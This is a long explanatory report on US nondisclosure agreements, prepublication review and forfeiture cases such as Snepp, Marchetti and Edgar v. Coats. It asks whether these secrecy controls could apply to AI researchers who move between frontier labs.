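# Lifelong secrecy agreements and prepublication review, and whether they could bind AI researchers who change labs

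## How secrecy obligations follow people out of a job

In the United States, people who work with government secrets sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before they see any of them, promising never to reveal certain information, even after they leave the job. Many also accept a duty of prepublication review. For the rest of their lives, they must show an agency anything they write or plan to say in public about their old field, and wait for its approval before anyone else sees it. All eighteen US intelligence agencies impose this duty on former employees, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that has challenged it in court.

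The companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier AI labs) have a related worry, that researchers will join a competitor and use what they learned at their old lab. Whether the government's methods could help these companies depends on how those methods work, much of which is set out in the forms that people sign.

### Classified information, clearances and compartments

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. The US rules come from a presidential order, currently Executive Order 13526 of 2009. An official with the power to classify chooses one of three levels (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) according to how much harm a leak could do. The information must also belong to one of eight subject categories. The CIA's web page for current and former staff, *Prepublication Classification Review Board*,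 lists the categories, which include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". The government must also own the information, have produced it or control it, according to The IT Law Wiki's summary of the order. A private company's own AI research will not normally meet that condition, even though the scientific category seems wide enough to cover it. (Nuclear weapons data is a special case, because Congress made it secret by statute.) Under the White House text of the order, unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so a fact can remain classified after newspapers have published it.

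A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. To get access, the person must also sign an NDA and need the particular information for their work, according to an excerpt from the official briefing booklet for new signers, reproduced by The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence that agencies show only to people admitted to a particular compartment. A compartment might cover a single source or one method of collection, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to it. People who are admitted receive a briefing, which officials call an indoctrination, and sign a further agreement. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced these separate SCI agreements through several form numbers in the 1980s. According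 to the same audit, a presidential directive called for one standard agreement for everybody with access to classified information, and officials issued the first version of this general form in September 1983.

### What the signers promise

The successor to that general form is Standard Form 312, or SF 312. Nearly five million people had to sign it when the government revised it in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists notice *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. People admitted to SCI also sign Form 4414. CIA staff sign the agency's own secrecy agreement. The CIA agreement's modern wording is public largely because of a lawsuit over a memoir by Edward Snowden, in which the judge quoted the main clauses in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2019). Snowden is the former intelligence contractor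 who gave journalists classified documents about US surveillance in 2013. The comparison below relies on *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, an article on the law and policy website Just Security, for the two general forms.

| | SF 312 | Form 4414 | CIA secrecy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Anyone with access to classified information at any level | Anyone with access to SCI | CIA officers; contractors sign a version that fits their contract |
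| What the signer must submit | Nothing as a matter of routine. A signer who is unsure whether information is classified must ask an official before disclosing it | Any writing, fiction included, that contains or purports to contain SCI, describes activities that produce or relate to it, or seems to the signer to derive from it | Any writing, fiction included, that mentions intelligence data or activities, or that might be based on classified information |
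| How long the duty lasts | For life | For life | For life, unless the CIA's director or a representative releases the signer in writing |

The three documents differ most in the second row. Under SF 312, signers decide what to publish and ask only when in doubt. Form 4414 removes that choice for one kind of material, and the CIA agreement removes it for a whole subject, since any mention of intelligence activities triggers the duty to submit the work for review.

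CIA officers therefore have to submit much that they are free to say. They promise silence only about information that is marked classified, or that they know is classified or under consideration for classification. The promise was broader in an earlier version, the CIA's *Secrecy Agreement*, which cites a 1978 classification order. It also covered information that should have been classified but that nobody had marked, and it required signers to find out what the agency considered secret. The duty to submit hardly changed between the two versions.

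The CIA tells former staff that they need approval for book reviews, blogs, speeches, screenplays and tattoos that touch on intelligence, but not for writing about gardening, wine tasting or stamp collecting. They must get approval before they show a draft to a co-author, an editor or a family member. The duty covers any topic on which they had access to classified information, even if it was outside their daily work.

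Many agencies have also written internal rules that go further than the forms. Just Security found that the FBI, for instance, required submission of all information its staff created or acquired in connection with their official duties. A 2024 intelligence directive set a common, narrower standard.

### Four kinds of control

These documents mix several methods of controlling a former employee, and it helps to keep them apart, because they fail in different ways.

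The simplest secrecy obligation is a promise of silence. It costs the agency almost nothing to administer and still applies when the signer changes jobs. In a question-and-answer sheet for an older SCI agreement, the CIA explained that the obligations apply regardless of which company or government agency the signer works for. Agencies have also had people renew the promise when they leave. In the CIA's *Termination Secrecy Agreement*, a departing officer reaffirmed the pledge and acknowledged that the espionage laws could apply to a breach. In an early CIA agreement, the employee promised not to publish anything about the agency or intelligence, secret or not, during or after the job. The weakness of a promise of silence is that the agency depends on the signer's judgment and may never learn of a breach.

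Prepublication review leaves the agency, not the former officer, to judge what is safe to publish. The reasoning is that a former officer has only some of the relevant information and may not realise what a harmless-looking detail would expose. The CIA describes a "mosaic effect", in which pieces of information that are safe separately do damage in combination. It applies this even to job applications. A former officer's résumé may not name specific countries, people or locations, give budget or staff numbers, or include technical details, and the agency asks people to submit no more than two résumés a year. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, only recommends that most of its former staff have a résumé reviewed before posting it on a public website, according to the DIA's *Prepublication Review*.

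Review formally covers conversation too, because the CIA counts oral communication to any unauthorised person as publication. But a reviewer can only read what somebody has prepared and submitted, so review works for manuscripts and prepared talks but does very little to control what a person says in conversation.

A third method limits the next job. Private businesses usually do this with a non-compete, a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set time. The government's versions tend to restrict work for foreign states. Under the CIA's *Post-Employment Agreement* (2003), the holder of a designated position agreed not to represent or advise any foreign government or foreign political party for three years after leaving. The agency could respond to a breach with a letter of reprimand, a refusal of all future contracts, a claim for the money earned, and the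 loss of federal retirement benefits, apart from the employee's own contributions. It could grant a waiver but had no obligation to. Limits on jobs can be enforced without detecting a disclosure, and a new employer is much easier to detect than a conversation. But they also stop people from doing work in which they might have revealed nothing. The 2003 agreement does not prevent a former officer from joining an ordinary private company immediately after leaving.

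The last method is punishment or forfeiture after the fact. Some disclosures are crimes. For the rest, the CIA agreement has the signer assign to the government, in advance, all earnings from a publication that breaks the agreement. This clause applies if the signer discloses forbidden information or fails to submit a text for review, so an author who skips review can lose the royalties from a book that contains no secrets. The Supreme Court approved the recovery of such earnings in 1980, in *Snepp v. United States*.

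Snowden's case shows how the clause is enforced. He had signed three secrecy agreements with the CIA and three with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In September 2019 he published *Permanent Record* without submitting it to either agency, and he had also shown slides marked Top Secret at public talks. The Justice Department said it was seeking only his earnings from the book and was not trying to stop it. Snowden argued that "disclosure" in the agreements meant roughly "first disclosure". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected this because the same information can be disclosed more than once. He also argued that the agencies would never have reviewed his work in good faith. The court answered that he could have submitted the book and asked a judge to examine a refusal, and that he had given up the argument by doing neither.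 It held him liable, which gave the government a claim to money, but the book was already on sale.

### Why courts distrust restraints on speech

The Justice Department's choice to pursue the money and leave the book alone reflects an old distinction in American law between punishing speech afterwards and barring it in advance, which is called prior restraint. Courts apply a strong presumption against prior restraints under the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. Someone who risks punishment can still speak, and a court can then examine what was said. Under a prior restraint, the public never hears the words and so cannot tell whether the ban was sensible, and an official may be able to suppress something simply by delaying. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed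 that publication would harm national security.

According to an article in Just Security, prepublication review is a prior restraint even when the employee has signed an NDA, and it is lawful only if the government tailors it to national security harm, gives reviewers narrow and definite standards, and provides safeguards against censorship. The article argues that the existing system falls short, but acknowledges that a federal appeals court has decided otherwise. In his 2015 law review note, *Till Death Do Us Part*, Casey takes no position on whether review is constitutional. He argues that agencies have too much discretion, and that this matters more than usual because former insiders are among the few people who can tell the public how secret agencies behave.

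Courts have nonetheless accepted prepublication review for people who signed agreements to submit to it. Intelligence officers accepted that duty in exchange for a job and access to secrets, whereas the newspapers in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case had promised the government nothing. The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so an AI lab that wrote a review clause into its own contracts would not face the same constitutional objection, though a government that ordered the lab to do so might.

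### The secrets of an AI lab

Companies have trade secrets rather than classified information. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. No government official has to designate it as secret. The protection ends once the information becomes generally known, whereas classified information would remain classified. A rival who discovers the same thing independently may also use it.

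The trade secrets that matter most here are algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others are used after the main training run, such as improving a model's answers with human ratings, or make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), raw datasets and anything already public. Insights are harder to lock up than weights, which are files, because an insight may be in code, a slide deck and several people's memories at once, and many staff may need it to do their work. Experts consulted for the report thought that an insight as compact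 as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years, so a lifelong duty looks excessive for at least part of what a lab knows.

An AI lab's position is quite unlike the CIA's. Its secrets are mostly private and unclassified, and it relies on contracts and trade secret law, while an agency has clearances and the espionage statutes. Much of what a lab wants to protect is know-how that researchers take with them when they join a rival. They may disclose it just by answering a new colleague's question, without publishing anything that a review board would see. The questions are which of the four controls, if any, could work on these researchers, and whether a lab could apply it alone or would need government support.

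## Snepp v. United States and the forfeited book earnings

Courts established the legal basis for two of these controls, prepublication review and the forfeiture of earnings, in lawsuits against former CIA officers who wrote about the agency in the 1970s. They ruled that the government may suppress only classified information that is not yet public, but they upheld forfeiture even for a book that contained no secrets.

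The CIA had rarely needed to test its agreements before then. Few former employees tried to publish in the 1950s and 1960s, and the agency reviewed their work informally, according to the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute filed for five former officials in a later constitutional challenge.

### What the CIA may censor

Victor Marchetti resigned from the CIA in 1969 after nearly fourteen years there, including a period as executive assistant to the deputy director. He published a novel about an invented "National Intelligence Agency", criticised the CIA in *The Nation*, and in March 1972 offered an article about his experiences to *Esquire* and six other publishers. The government went to court to stop him, saying the article contained classified information. By May a trial judge had ordered Marchetti to send the CIA anything he wrote about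 the agency or about intelligence, including fiction, thirty days before he released it to anyone. The order also barred him from publishing anything on those subjects without the agency's permission.

Marchetti appealed to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that the previous year's Pentagon Papers decision ruled out such an order. In *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti*, Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972) agreed that the First Amendment limits what the government can make its employees keep secret, even by contract. The CIA could hold Marchetti to his promise only for classified information he had learned in his job that was not already public. Otherwise he could write about the agency and criticise it like any other citizen. The court upheld the substance of the order but sent it back to the trial judge to be narrowed.

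Haynsworth gave a practical reason for allowing a prior restraint. The threat of prosecution might deter most leaks, but he thought the possible harm was so great that the government needed more certainty. One precedent the court cited was an older Supreme Court case in which the government had enforced a secrecy agreement against a private contractor that wanted to reveal the technical details of a torpedo to other potential customers. The contractor had made its promise to the government, so the case offers little help to a company that wants to protect its own designs.

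Because the order restrained speech in advance, Haynsworth attached conditions. The CIA had to answer within thirty days, and an author could ask a judge to review a refusal but would have to bring the case. The judge could decide only whether the information was classified and whether an earlier disclosure had made it public. The executive would decide whether the classification made sense. Judge Craven agreed with the rest of the ruling but not with this limit on review, since he saw no reason to protect "the frivolous and the absurd" along with real secrets.

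When Marchetti resigned, he signed a second document, an oath never to reveal information about the CIA's operations, staff or budget to anyone, including "any future governmental or private employer". Haynsworth said that the court would not enforce the oath against unclassified information, and that it was generally unenforceable as a contract because Marchetti had apparently received nothing in exchange for it. By that reasoning, an employer should get the promise at hiring, in exchange for the job, or pay for it when the employee leaves.

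### The book with blank spaces

Marchetti then wrote a book, *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, with John Marks, a former State Department employee. The CIA demanded 339 deletions but reduced the number to 168 after negotiations. Marchetti, Marks and their publisher, Alfred A. Knopf, sued for permission to print those 168 passages.

The trial showed how hard it can be to prove that a fact is classified. The CIA's four deputy directors testified that all 168 passages revealed classified information, but for most passages they could not say who had classified it. The agency also produced documents stamped "Top Secret". The judge was unconvinced, because a document with that stamp may contain harmless sentences as well as secret ones. In his view, a fact became classified only when an officer consciously decided to classify it, and he found evidence of such a decision for just 26 passages.

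In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, Haynsworth (1975) held that the trial judge had demanded far too much of the government. Courts normally presume that officials have done their jobs properly, and he applied this "presumption of regularity" to the officers who stamped the documents. The government then had to show only that each passage contained the kind of information officials are required to classify, and that the information came from a stamped document.

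The same ruling gave authors one new protection. Congress had amended the Freedom of Information Act in 1974 to let judges check whether officials had classified a document properly. Haynsworth reasoned that an author should be able to publish anything an ordinary citizen could force the CIA to release. A court could therefore suppress a passage only if the information was both classified and eligible for classification. This partly reversed the position he had taken three years earlier.

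Haynsworth was stricter about what counted as public. Only an official disclosure, not press reports, would release Marchetti and Marks from their promises. They had offered five magazine articles as proof that some of their material was already known, and Marks had refused five times to say whether he was the source. If leaks counted, an insider could plant a secret in the press and then publish it openly. Haynsworth also thought that readers treat a rumour differently once somebody in a position to know has confirmed it. The same is true of technical secrets. A researcher who confirms that a rumoured training method works tells a competitor that it is worth investing in, even if the method had already appeared on a blog.

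The Fourth Circuit sent the case back for new findings under the lighter burden of proof. The book had been published with blank spaces in place of the 168 passages. A research group later sought the missing text under the Freedom of Information Act and lost, according to the news report *Federal Court Supports CIA on 1974 Knopf Book*.

### Snepp's promise and his book

Frank Snepp was the CIA's chief strategy analyst in Vietnam at the end of the war. When he joined the agency in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about it, or about intelligence generally, without its approval, during his employment or afterwards. He came home in 1975 angry about the evacuation of Saigon, in which the Americans had left behind thousands of Vietnamese who had worked for them. A 1981 Washington Monthly article sympathetic to Snepp reported that he repeatedly asked his superiors for an internal inquiry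 and that they refused.

Snepp resigned in January 1976, when he had already arranged a publisher and received an advance, according to the 1979 appeals court opinion in *U.S. v. Snepp*. When he left, he signed a second agreement, which covered classified information and anything about the CIA that the agency had not made public. He later argued that this agreement had replaced the first and freed him from review. He kept the publisher's name secret and met his editor in parks and safe houses because he feared that the CIA would stop the book as it had stopped Marchetti's article.

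Random House published *Decent Interval* in November 1977, and Snepp admitted in the trial court, in *United States v. Snepp*, that he had never submitted the manuscript. The book was on sale before the government could act. According to CAFE's *An Implicit Obligation*, the attorney general sued in February 1978 at the prompting of the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner. The government asked for a ruling that Snepp had broken his contract, an order requiring him to submit his future writing, and a constructive trust over his profits.

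In response to questions from Snepp's lawyers, the government said that, for the purposes of the lawsuit, it did not claim that the book contained classified information or any information about the CIA that the agency had not made public. The trial judge therefore stopped the defence from exploring the question, and no court ever examined the book for secrets.

At trial, the government won everything it had asked for. The Fourth Circuit agreed that Snepp had broken a valid contract and must submit his future work for review, but it refused the constructive trust. The judges reasoned that Snepp had a right to publish unclassified information, so his duty of loyalty to the CIA covered only classified material. They left the government with nominal damages (a token sum) and the chance to ask a jury for punitive damages if it could prove that Snepp had deceived the agency.

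Both sides asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The government said it wanted its request considered only if the Court took up Snepp's appeal, because the damages it already had "appear[ed] to be sufficient". In February 1980 the Court decided the case on these preliminary filings, without full written arguments or a hearing. Its unsigned opinion restored the constructive trust, with three justices dissenting.

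### Why skipping review was enough

In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court treated Snepp's promise to submit his work to the CIA as separate from his promise to keep secrets, so he could break one without breaking the other. The government did not dispute that he could publish unclassified information, but it argued that he should have let the CIA decide what was unclassified.

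The majority relied on the usual argument for review, that a former officer knows too little to judge alone what is safe to publish. Some will guess wrong, and nobody will find out until the book has been published. On this view, Snepp did harm by taking the decision away from the CIA, whether or not he guessed right. The majority added that foreign intelligence services and informants will stop passing information to the agency unless they see that it can control its staff. Turner had testified that some sources had quit, and that others were nervous, because of Snepp's book "and others like it".

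The Court chose its remedy because of a related problem of proof. The harm from such a book could not be measured in money, and a token award would deter no one. To win punitive damages, the government might have to reveal in open court some of the secrets Snepp had promised to protect, a risk it would seldom take. A constructive trust avoids these problems. The court treats the royalties as money Snepp was holding on the government's behalf and requires him to hand it over. The government needs to prove only that he promised to submit his work, that he did not do so, and that the book earned money. It need not prove that he disclosed a secret or that the government lost anything.

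The majority thought this remedy was also fair to authors, because it takes only what the breach earned and cannot impose a penalty out of proportion to their gain. The majority rejected Snepp's free speech argument in a footnote, reasoning that he had signed voluntarily, that the agreement was a "reasonable means" of protecting a vital interest, and that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions even if he had signed nothing.

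### Stevens's dissent

Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought that the majority had taken money Snepp would have earned anyway. If Snepp had submitted the manuscript, the CIA could have removed only classified material. The agency conceded that the book contained none, so it would have had to approve the book unchanged. His profits therefore came from lawful writing and not from his failure to submit it for review. Stevens agreed that a constructive trust would have been appropriate if Snepp had profited from confidential information. The majority did not answer Stevens's argument directly and relied on the breach of trust itself and the need to deter others.

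Stevens also doubted the evidence of harm. Turner had not said which other books he meant, and the trial judge had stopped Snepp's lawyers from asking him that or whether any particular source had stopped cooperating because of *Decent Interval*. Turner said that the harmful publications mainly identified sources and methods, and Snepp maintained that he had identified neither. That leaves very little to support the finding that *Decent Interval* harmed the country.

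Stevens's dissent compares Snepp's promise with a non-compete, and this is the part of the dissent that matters most for private employers. Courts enforce a non-compete only if it is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer, is no longer or broader than that interest requires, and does not harm the public more than it helps the employer. A lifelong promise with no geographical limit would usually fail this test. Stevens quoted a 1916 British judgment, which held that employees may use the skill and knowledge they gained in a job, but not the employer's trade secrets. He saw no reason to treat the CIA's contract more leniently.

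The majority replied that private law about competition "simply has no bearing" on a contract that the CIA's director makes under a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources. A frontier AI lab has no such duty, so it could not easily rely on *Snepp* if it asked a court to enforce a lifelong review clause, and it would have to contend with the body of law that Stevens described. Labs do have some support, because the majority and Stevens both accepted that an employee who profits from an employer's confidential information can lose the profits, even without a written contract. Stevens also cited a legal manual that applied this rule to trade secrets.

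### What Snepp paid

Snepp had received about $60,000 in advances when the government sued. The Washington Monthly reported that by 1981 he had forfeited about $150,000 and was nearly broke. He told a reporter in 1986 that he had handed over more than $200,000 in all and spent more than $100,000 on his legal battles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's Reach Still Felt by Ex-Agent as Author, Critic*.

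The court order covering Snepp's future writing has probably hurt him more than losing the royalties did. Anyone who signed the CIA's agreement has to submit their work for review, but Snepp can also be punished for contempt of court if he doesn't. He said the order covered even his lecture notes, and that he worried about the censors when he wrote to friends.

In November 1985 Snepp submitted an outline for a television series about his own case. The CIA's reviewers required eleven deletions. Snepp appealed within the agency, which eventually withdrew all but one. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1990) acknowledged that his television deal had collapsed by then. He went back to court and asked for damages and for a change to the order that would require the CIA to sue whenever it wanted to block something. The trial judge refused, finding that the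 agency had made diligent efforts to meet its deadline.

The appeal depended on a line in the Supreme Court's 1980 decision, which said that if Snepp had submitted his book and the two sides had failed to agree, the CIA "would have borne the burden of seeking an injunction". Snepp took this to mean that the agency must always go to court first. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the CIA might have to sue an author who threatens to publish anyway, but an author who wants permission has to sue for it. Since publishing without permission can cost an author everything the book earns, few will choose to wait for the CIA to sue.

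### How closely judges check the CIA's reasons

For authors who do submit their work, much depends on what a judge requires of the agency. The best-known ruling on this comes from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in a case brought by Ralph McGehee, a former CIA officer. In March 1981 he submitted an article claiming that the CIA was spreading false information about the conflict in El Salvador and giving earlier examples from Iran, Vietnam, Chile and Indonesia. The agency replied within four days that parts of the article were secret. McGehee published it in *The Nation* without those parts and then sued.

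Judge Wald (1983), in *Ralph W. McGehee v. William Casey*, decided that courts should consider each classification afresh but defer to the CIA's explanation if it is detailed and reasoned. The agency must show with "reasonable specificity" how the deleted words connect to the harm it fears. Judges can read its evidence in private. If the agency offers no rational explanation, courts cannot rely on the presumption of regularity instead, so this test is harder for the government than the one in *Knopf*. Wald gave two reasons for reviewing the CIA's deletions more closely than courts review decisions to withhold a document somebody has requested. McGehee already had the information and wanted to speak, which gave him a stronger claim under the First Amendment. He also knew what the deleted passages said, so he could argue about them.

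McGehee still lost, because the judges read the CIA's sworn statements and found a real risk that the deleted passages would expose intelligence sources and methods. An author who says a fact is already public must show where it was published, since the CIA cannot search everything ever printed.

The classification rules then in force, like the current ones, covered scientific and technological matters "relating to the national security". Wald pointed out that this wording defines the category by national security, the vague idea that the list of categories was supposed to make precise. The CIA had not relied on the category in McGehee's case, so the court did not decide whether it was too vague to justify censorship, a question that would matter for AI research.

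Wald also wrote a separate statement noting that neither the agency nor the judges had weighed what the public might gain from learning a classified fact. She did not think judges had the authority to weigh this, but she wanted some government institution to do it.

### Whether forfeiture deters anyone

The CIA received 43 submissions for review in 1977 and 8,400 in 2015, according to the petition by the ACLU and the Knight Institute. Some of that growth may have come from authors who had heard what happened to Snepp. But over the same period agencies also extended the duty to submit work for review to more people and classified far more information, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the threat of forfeiture.

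Before 1980, former CIA officers who skipped review faced little risk of losing their earnings. The Washington Monthly named several who had published without review and kept their earnings, including the columnist William F. Buckley and Miles Copeland, who boasted about it in the foreword to his 1974 book. According to the magazine, the government chose Snepp precisely because he had revealed no secrets. If he could lose his royalties, no critic of the agency could feel safe skipping review.

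The remedy takes only the author's gain, a limit the Supreme Court considered a virtue. It removes the financial reason to publish without approval, because the government gets the money, but an author who mainly wants people to read the book still gets readers. Snepp said this was his aim, while the government said he wanted the money.

*Snepp* did not deter a former CIA officer who wrote as Ishmael Jones. He submitted *The Human Factor*, a book about dysfunction in the agency, and published it after the reviewers withheld permission. When the government sued, he argued that he had disclosed nothing classified and that the CIA had broken the agreement first by failing to review the book in good faith. The court sided with the CIA and barred him from demanding evidence from the agency. By late 2011, three decades after *Snepp*, prosecutors were preparing to confiscate his proceeds, according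 to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pre-Publication Review as a Secrecy Battleground*, which does not give the amount.

The same article describes the case of Anthony Shaffer, a military intelligence officer who followed the approved process and ended up suing over cuts to his memoir of the war in Afghanistan. The government denied him access to his own original manuscript, saying that it contained classified information and he no longer had a clearance. Casey's law review note recounts that copies of the uncut book were already in circulation, although the government had paid the publisher nearly $50,000 to destroy the first edition. When compliance leads to disputes like this, the government has to rely more on the threat of forfeiture to keep authors in the system.

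Mark Bissonnette, a former Navy SEAL, took part in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. He described it the following year in *No Easy Day*, a bestseller he published as Mark Owen without submitting it for review. In a 2016 settlement he agreed to pay the government more than $6.6 million. He accepted that he should have submitted the book and said he had followed bad legal advice. A threat of forfeiture cannot deter an author who wrongly believes that the duty does not apply. The settlement may have led other veterans to check whether they must submit their books, but it came four years after publication, too late to keep anything in this one from readers.

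Edward Snowden's case involved a similar sum. After the 2019 ruling against him, a court awarded the government the proceeds of *Permanent Record*, an estimated $5.2 million, and any future earnings from the book, according to Vumetric's *US govt wins right to snaffle Edward Snowden's $5m+ book royalties* (2020). The order also covered his fees from 56 speeches, which were thought to exceed $1 million. A statement quoted by the American Booksellers Association said he "preferred to risk his future royalties" rather than submit his experiences to what it called improper censorship. He also used the ruling to advertise the book. He was already living in Russia and facing criminal charges for his 2013 disclosures, so losing the royalties added little to his troubles.

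In all these cases the money was easy to trace, because a publisher pays royalties on a particular book. (The government sought the same remedy against John Bolton, a former national security adviser, before dropping the lawsuit in 2021.) A researcher who takes a secret algorithmic insight to a rival lab receives a salary and perhaps shares, but the lab would have paid most of that for the researcher's general ability even without it. A court would have to work out how much of the pay was due to the secret.

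### Spycatcher and Blake

British courts also had to decide what to do about a secret that was already out and who should keep the profits. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the domestic security service MI5, had moved to Australia, where British judges could not easily reach him. His memoir, *Spycatcher*, went on sale in the United States in July 1987, and travellers could bring copies back to Britain. The British government still tried to stop London newspapers from reporting its contents.

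In October 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make the ban permanent. The judges were sure that Wright had broken a lifelong duty of confidence, but anybody in Britain who wanted the book could get it, so an order against the newspapers would protect nothing. They did make *The Sunday Times* give up its profits from one extract, because the paper had printed it just before the American edition appeared. The American rule in *Knopf* is harsher on insiders, who have to stay silent until the government itself discloses the information, but the British decision was mainly about third parties, who had made no promise of secrecy.

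George Blake's case concerned the earnings from his autobiography. Blake had worked for the foreign intelligence service MI6 while spying for the Soviet Union. He went to prison in 1961, escaped five years later and settled in Moscow. In 1990 a London publisher published the book, having agreed to pay him £150,000 in advances. About £90,000 was still unpaid when the government went to court. None of the information in the book was still confidential, but in 1944 Blake had signed an undertaking never to publish official information from his work, in a book or in the press.

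In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) the House of Lords awarded the government the unpaid money, with one judge dissenting. English courts had normally made people who broke a contract pay for the other side's loss, but the government had no measurable loss. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, held that a court may take the profits instead in exceptional cases, where the usual remedies are inadequate and the other side has a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity. He noted how similar the facts were to Snepp's. He based the award on the broken contract itself, so he did not need to call Blake's earnings trust property, as the American court had done with Snepp's.

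Lord Nicholls expected such awards to be rare in ordinary business. In his view, a breach would not justify one merely because it was deliberate and cynical, or because it allowed the defendant to make a more profitable contract elsewhere. An employee who leaves for a better-paying rival is usually in the second situation.

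## Edgar v. Haines and the workings of prepublication review

Most of the authors who lost their earnings had published without permission. Agencies also receive thousands of submissions a year from people who keep their promise to submit their work before publishing it. In April 2019 four former officials who had submitted work for review, and one who had not, asked a federal court to strike down the review systems of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Lawyers from the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute represented them. The plaintiffs lost, but the case made public a good deal about how review works day to day. In 2024 the director of national intelligence changed some of the rules they had complained about.

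### Five authors

Judge George Hazel summarised the five plaintiffs' accounts, taken from their complaint, in *Edgar v. Coats* (2020), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. The government asked him to dismiss the case before either side had produced evidence, so he had to treat the accounts as true, and no court ever tested them.

Richard Immerman, a historian of US foreign relations, took leave from Temple University to work at ODNI from 2007 to 2009. In January 2013 he submitted a history of the CIA for review. He said that he had cited a public source for every fact and used nothing classified from his time in government. ODNI sent part of the manuscript to the CIA, and some weeks later told him that the CIA was reading all of it. In July he learned that he could publish only with extensive deletions, which nobody explained to him. They included information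 that the CIA itself had already published and citations to newspaper articles. He appealed and met two CIA officials in September. After a process that took ten months, he published about 80 per cent of what the reviewers had originally cut.

Mark Fallon spent most of his career as a Navy investigator and wrote a book about the Bush administration's treatment of prisoners under interrogation. Former colleagues told him that he did not have to submit it for review. In June 2016 he asked the Defense Department's review office, which told him that review was voluntary. Four months later a department official noticed the book on Amazon and wrote to tell him that review was compulsory. He submitted the manuscript on 4 January 2017. The department finished its own review within a week but then sent the book to other agencies, which it would not name. They took until late August, and Fallon had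 to make 113 deletions. By then he had missed his March publication date and cancelled events, and his publisher had threatened to drop the book. He thought every deletion unjustified but accepted them all to avoid further delay.

Timothy Edgar, who had worked on civil liberties at ODNI, submitted a book about mass surveillance for prepublication review in October 2016 and waited three months. Some of the reviewers' deletions concerned events after he left the government. He did not appeal, partly because he wanted the book to come out while people still cared about the subject, and partly because he would need the same reviewers again.

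Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst of Soviet policy, had submitted nine books. The agency cleared most of them in under two months, but it spent eleven months on *Whistleblower at the CIA*, which appeared in 2017. It told him to remove passages about armed drones, although he knew about them only from the press. Goodman had also published some newspaper articles without submitting them, because they were urgent and he was sure they were harmless. The CIA sent him at least six letters reminding him of his duty to submit his work, and in one it threatened to refer him to the Justice Department.

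Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine Corps officer with a Secret clearance, never submitted anything for review. In March 2019 she published a memoir about sexism, racism and sexual violence in the military. She learned only on the eve of publication, from her lawyers in this case, that she might have needed permission.

### How much the agencies review, and how slowly

The CIA set up a board in the 1970s to review manuscripts by its current staff, and extended the board's authority to former staff in 1977. The board received 43 submissions that year, at the beginning of the modern system, and 8,400 in 2015, of which about 3,400 were manuscripts. The complaint cited a draft report by the CIA's inspector general, which suggested that a book-length manuscript would take a year to review.

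The agencies' targets were far shorter. The CIA generally aimed to finish within 30 days, ODNI within 30 calendar days and the NSA within 25. The Defense Department told authors to submit books at least 30 working days before publication. The court's summary gives exact dates for four reviews.

| Work | Submitted | First decision | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immerman, *The Hidden Hand* | 25 January 2013 | 12 July 2013 | 168 |
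| Edgar, *Beyond Snowden* | 10 October 2016 | 12 January 2017 | 94 |
| Fallon, *Unjustifiable Means* | 4 January 2017 | 25 August 2017 | 233 |
| Fallon and a co-author, a book chapter | 10 August 2018 | 11 February 2019 | 185 |

These cases are not typical, since people whose reviews are quick have little reason to sue. But they suggest that much of the delay comes from referrals to other agencies. All four went to at least one other agency, and Fallon's book spent one week with the department responsible for it and more than seven months with the others. The responsible agency has no power to hurry the rest. Just Security found that agencies have little incentive to make referrals promptly, and that those receiving them do not seem to apply the deadlines they set for their own authors.

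### The rulings

The five plaintiffs made two legal claims. One was that prepublication review broke the rules for prior restraints. In 1965 the Supreme Court had struck down a Maryland law that required a state board to approve films before cinemas could show them, because the board had no time limit and the law did not guarantee a prompt decision by a judge. The Court said a censor must either approve a film or go to court and prove that it can be banned. If the same rule applied to prepublication review, an agency would have to meet a deadline and sue whenever it refused permission.

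The plaintiffs also claimed that the submission rules were too vague. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if officials can apply it however they like. The plaintiffs objected to the CIA's demand to see anything "intelligence related" and to the Defense Department's rule covering "subjects of significant concern" to the department.

Judge Hazel first had to decide whether the plaintiffs could sue. The government pointed out that they had published a great deal and planned to publish more. It also argued that review helped authors by protecting them from punishment for revealing secrets, an argument Hazel called "peculiar". Just Security noted that, at the time, an agency could still penalise an author after approving a text if somebody later found classified information in it. Hazel let the case go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly described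 avoiding subjects they would otherwise have written about, and a reasonable person in their position might do the same.

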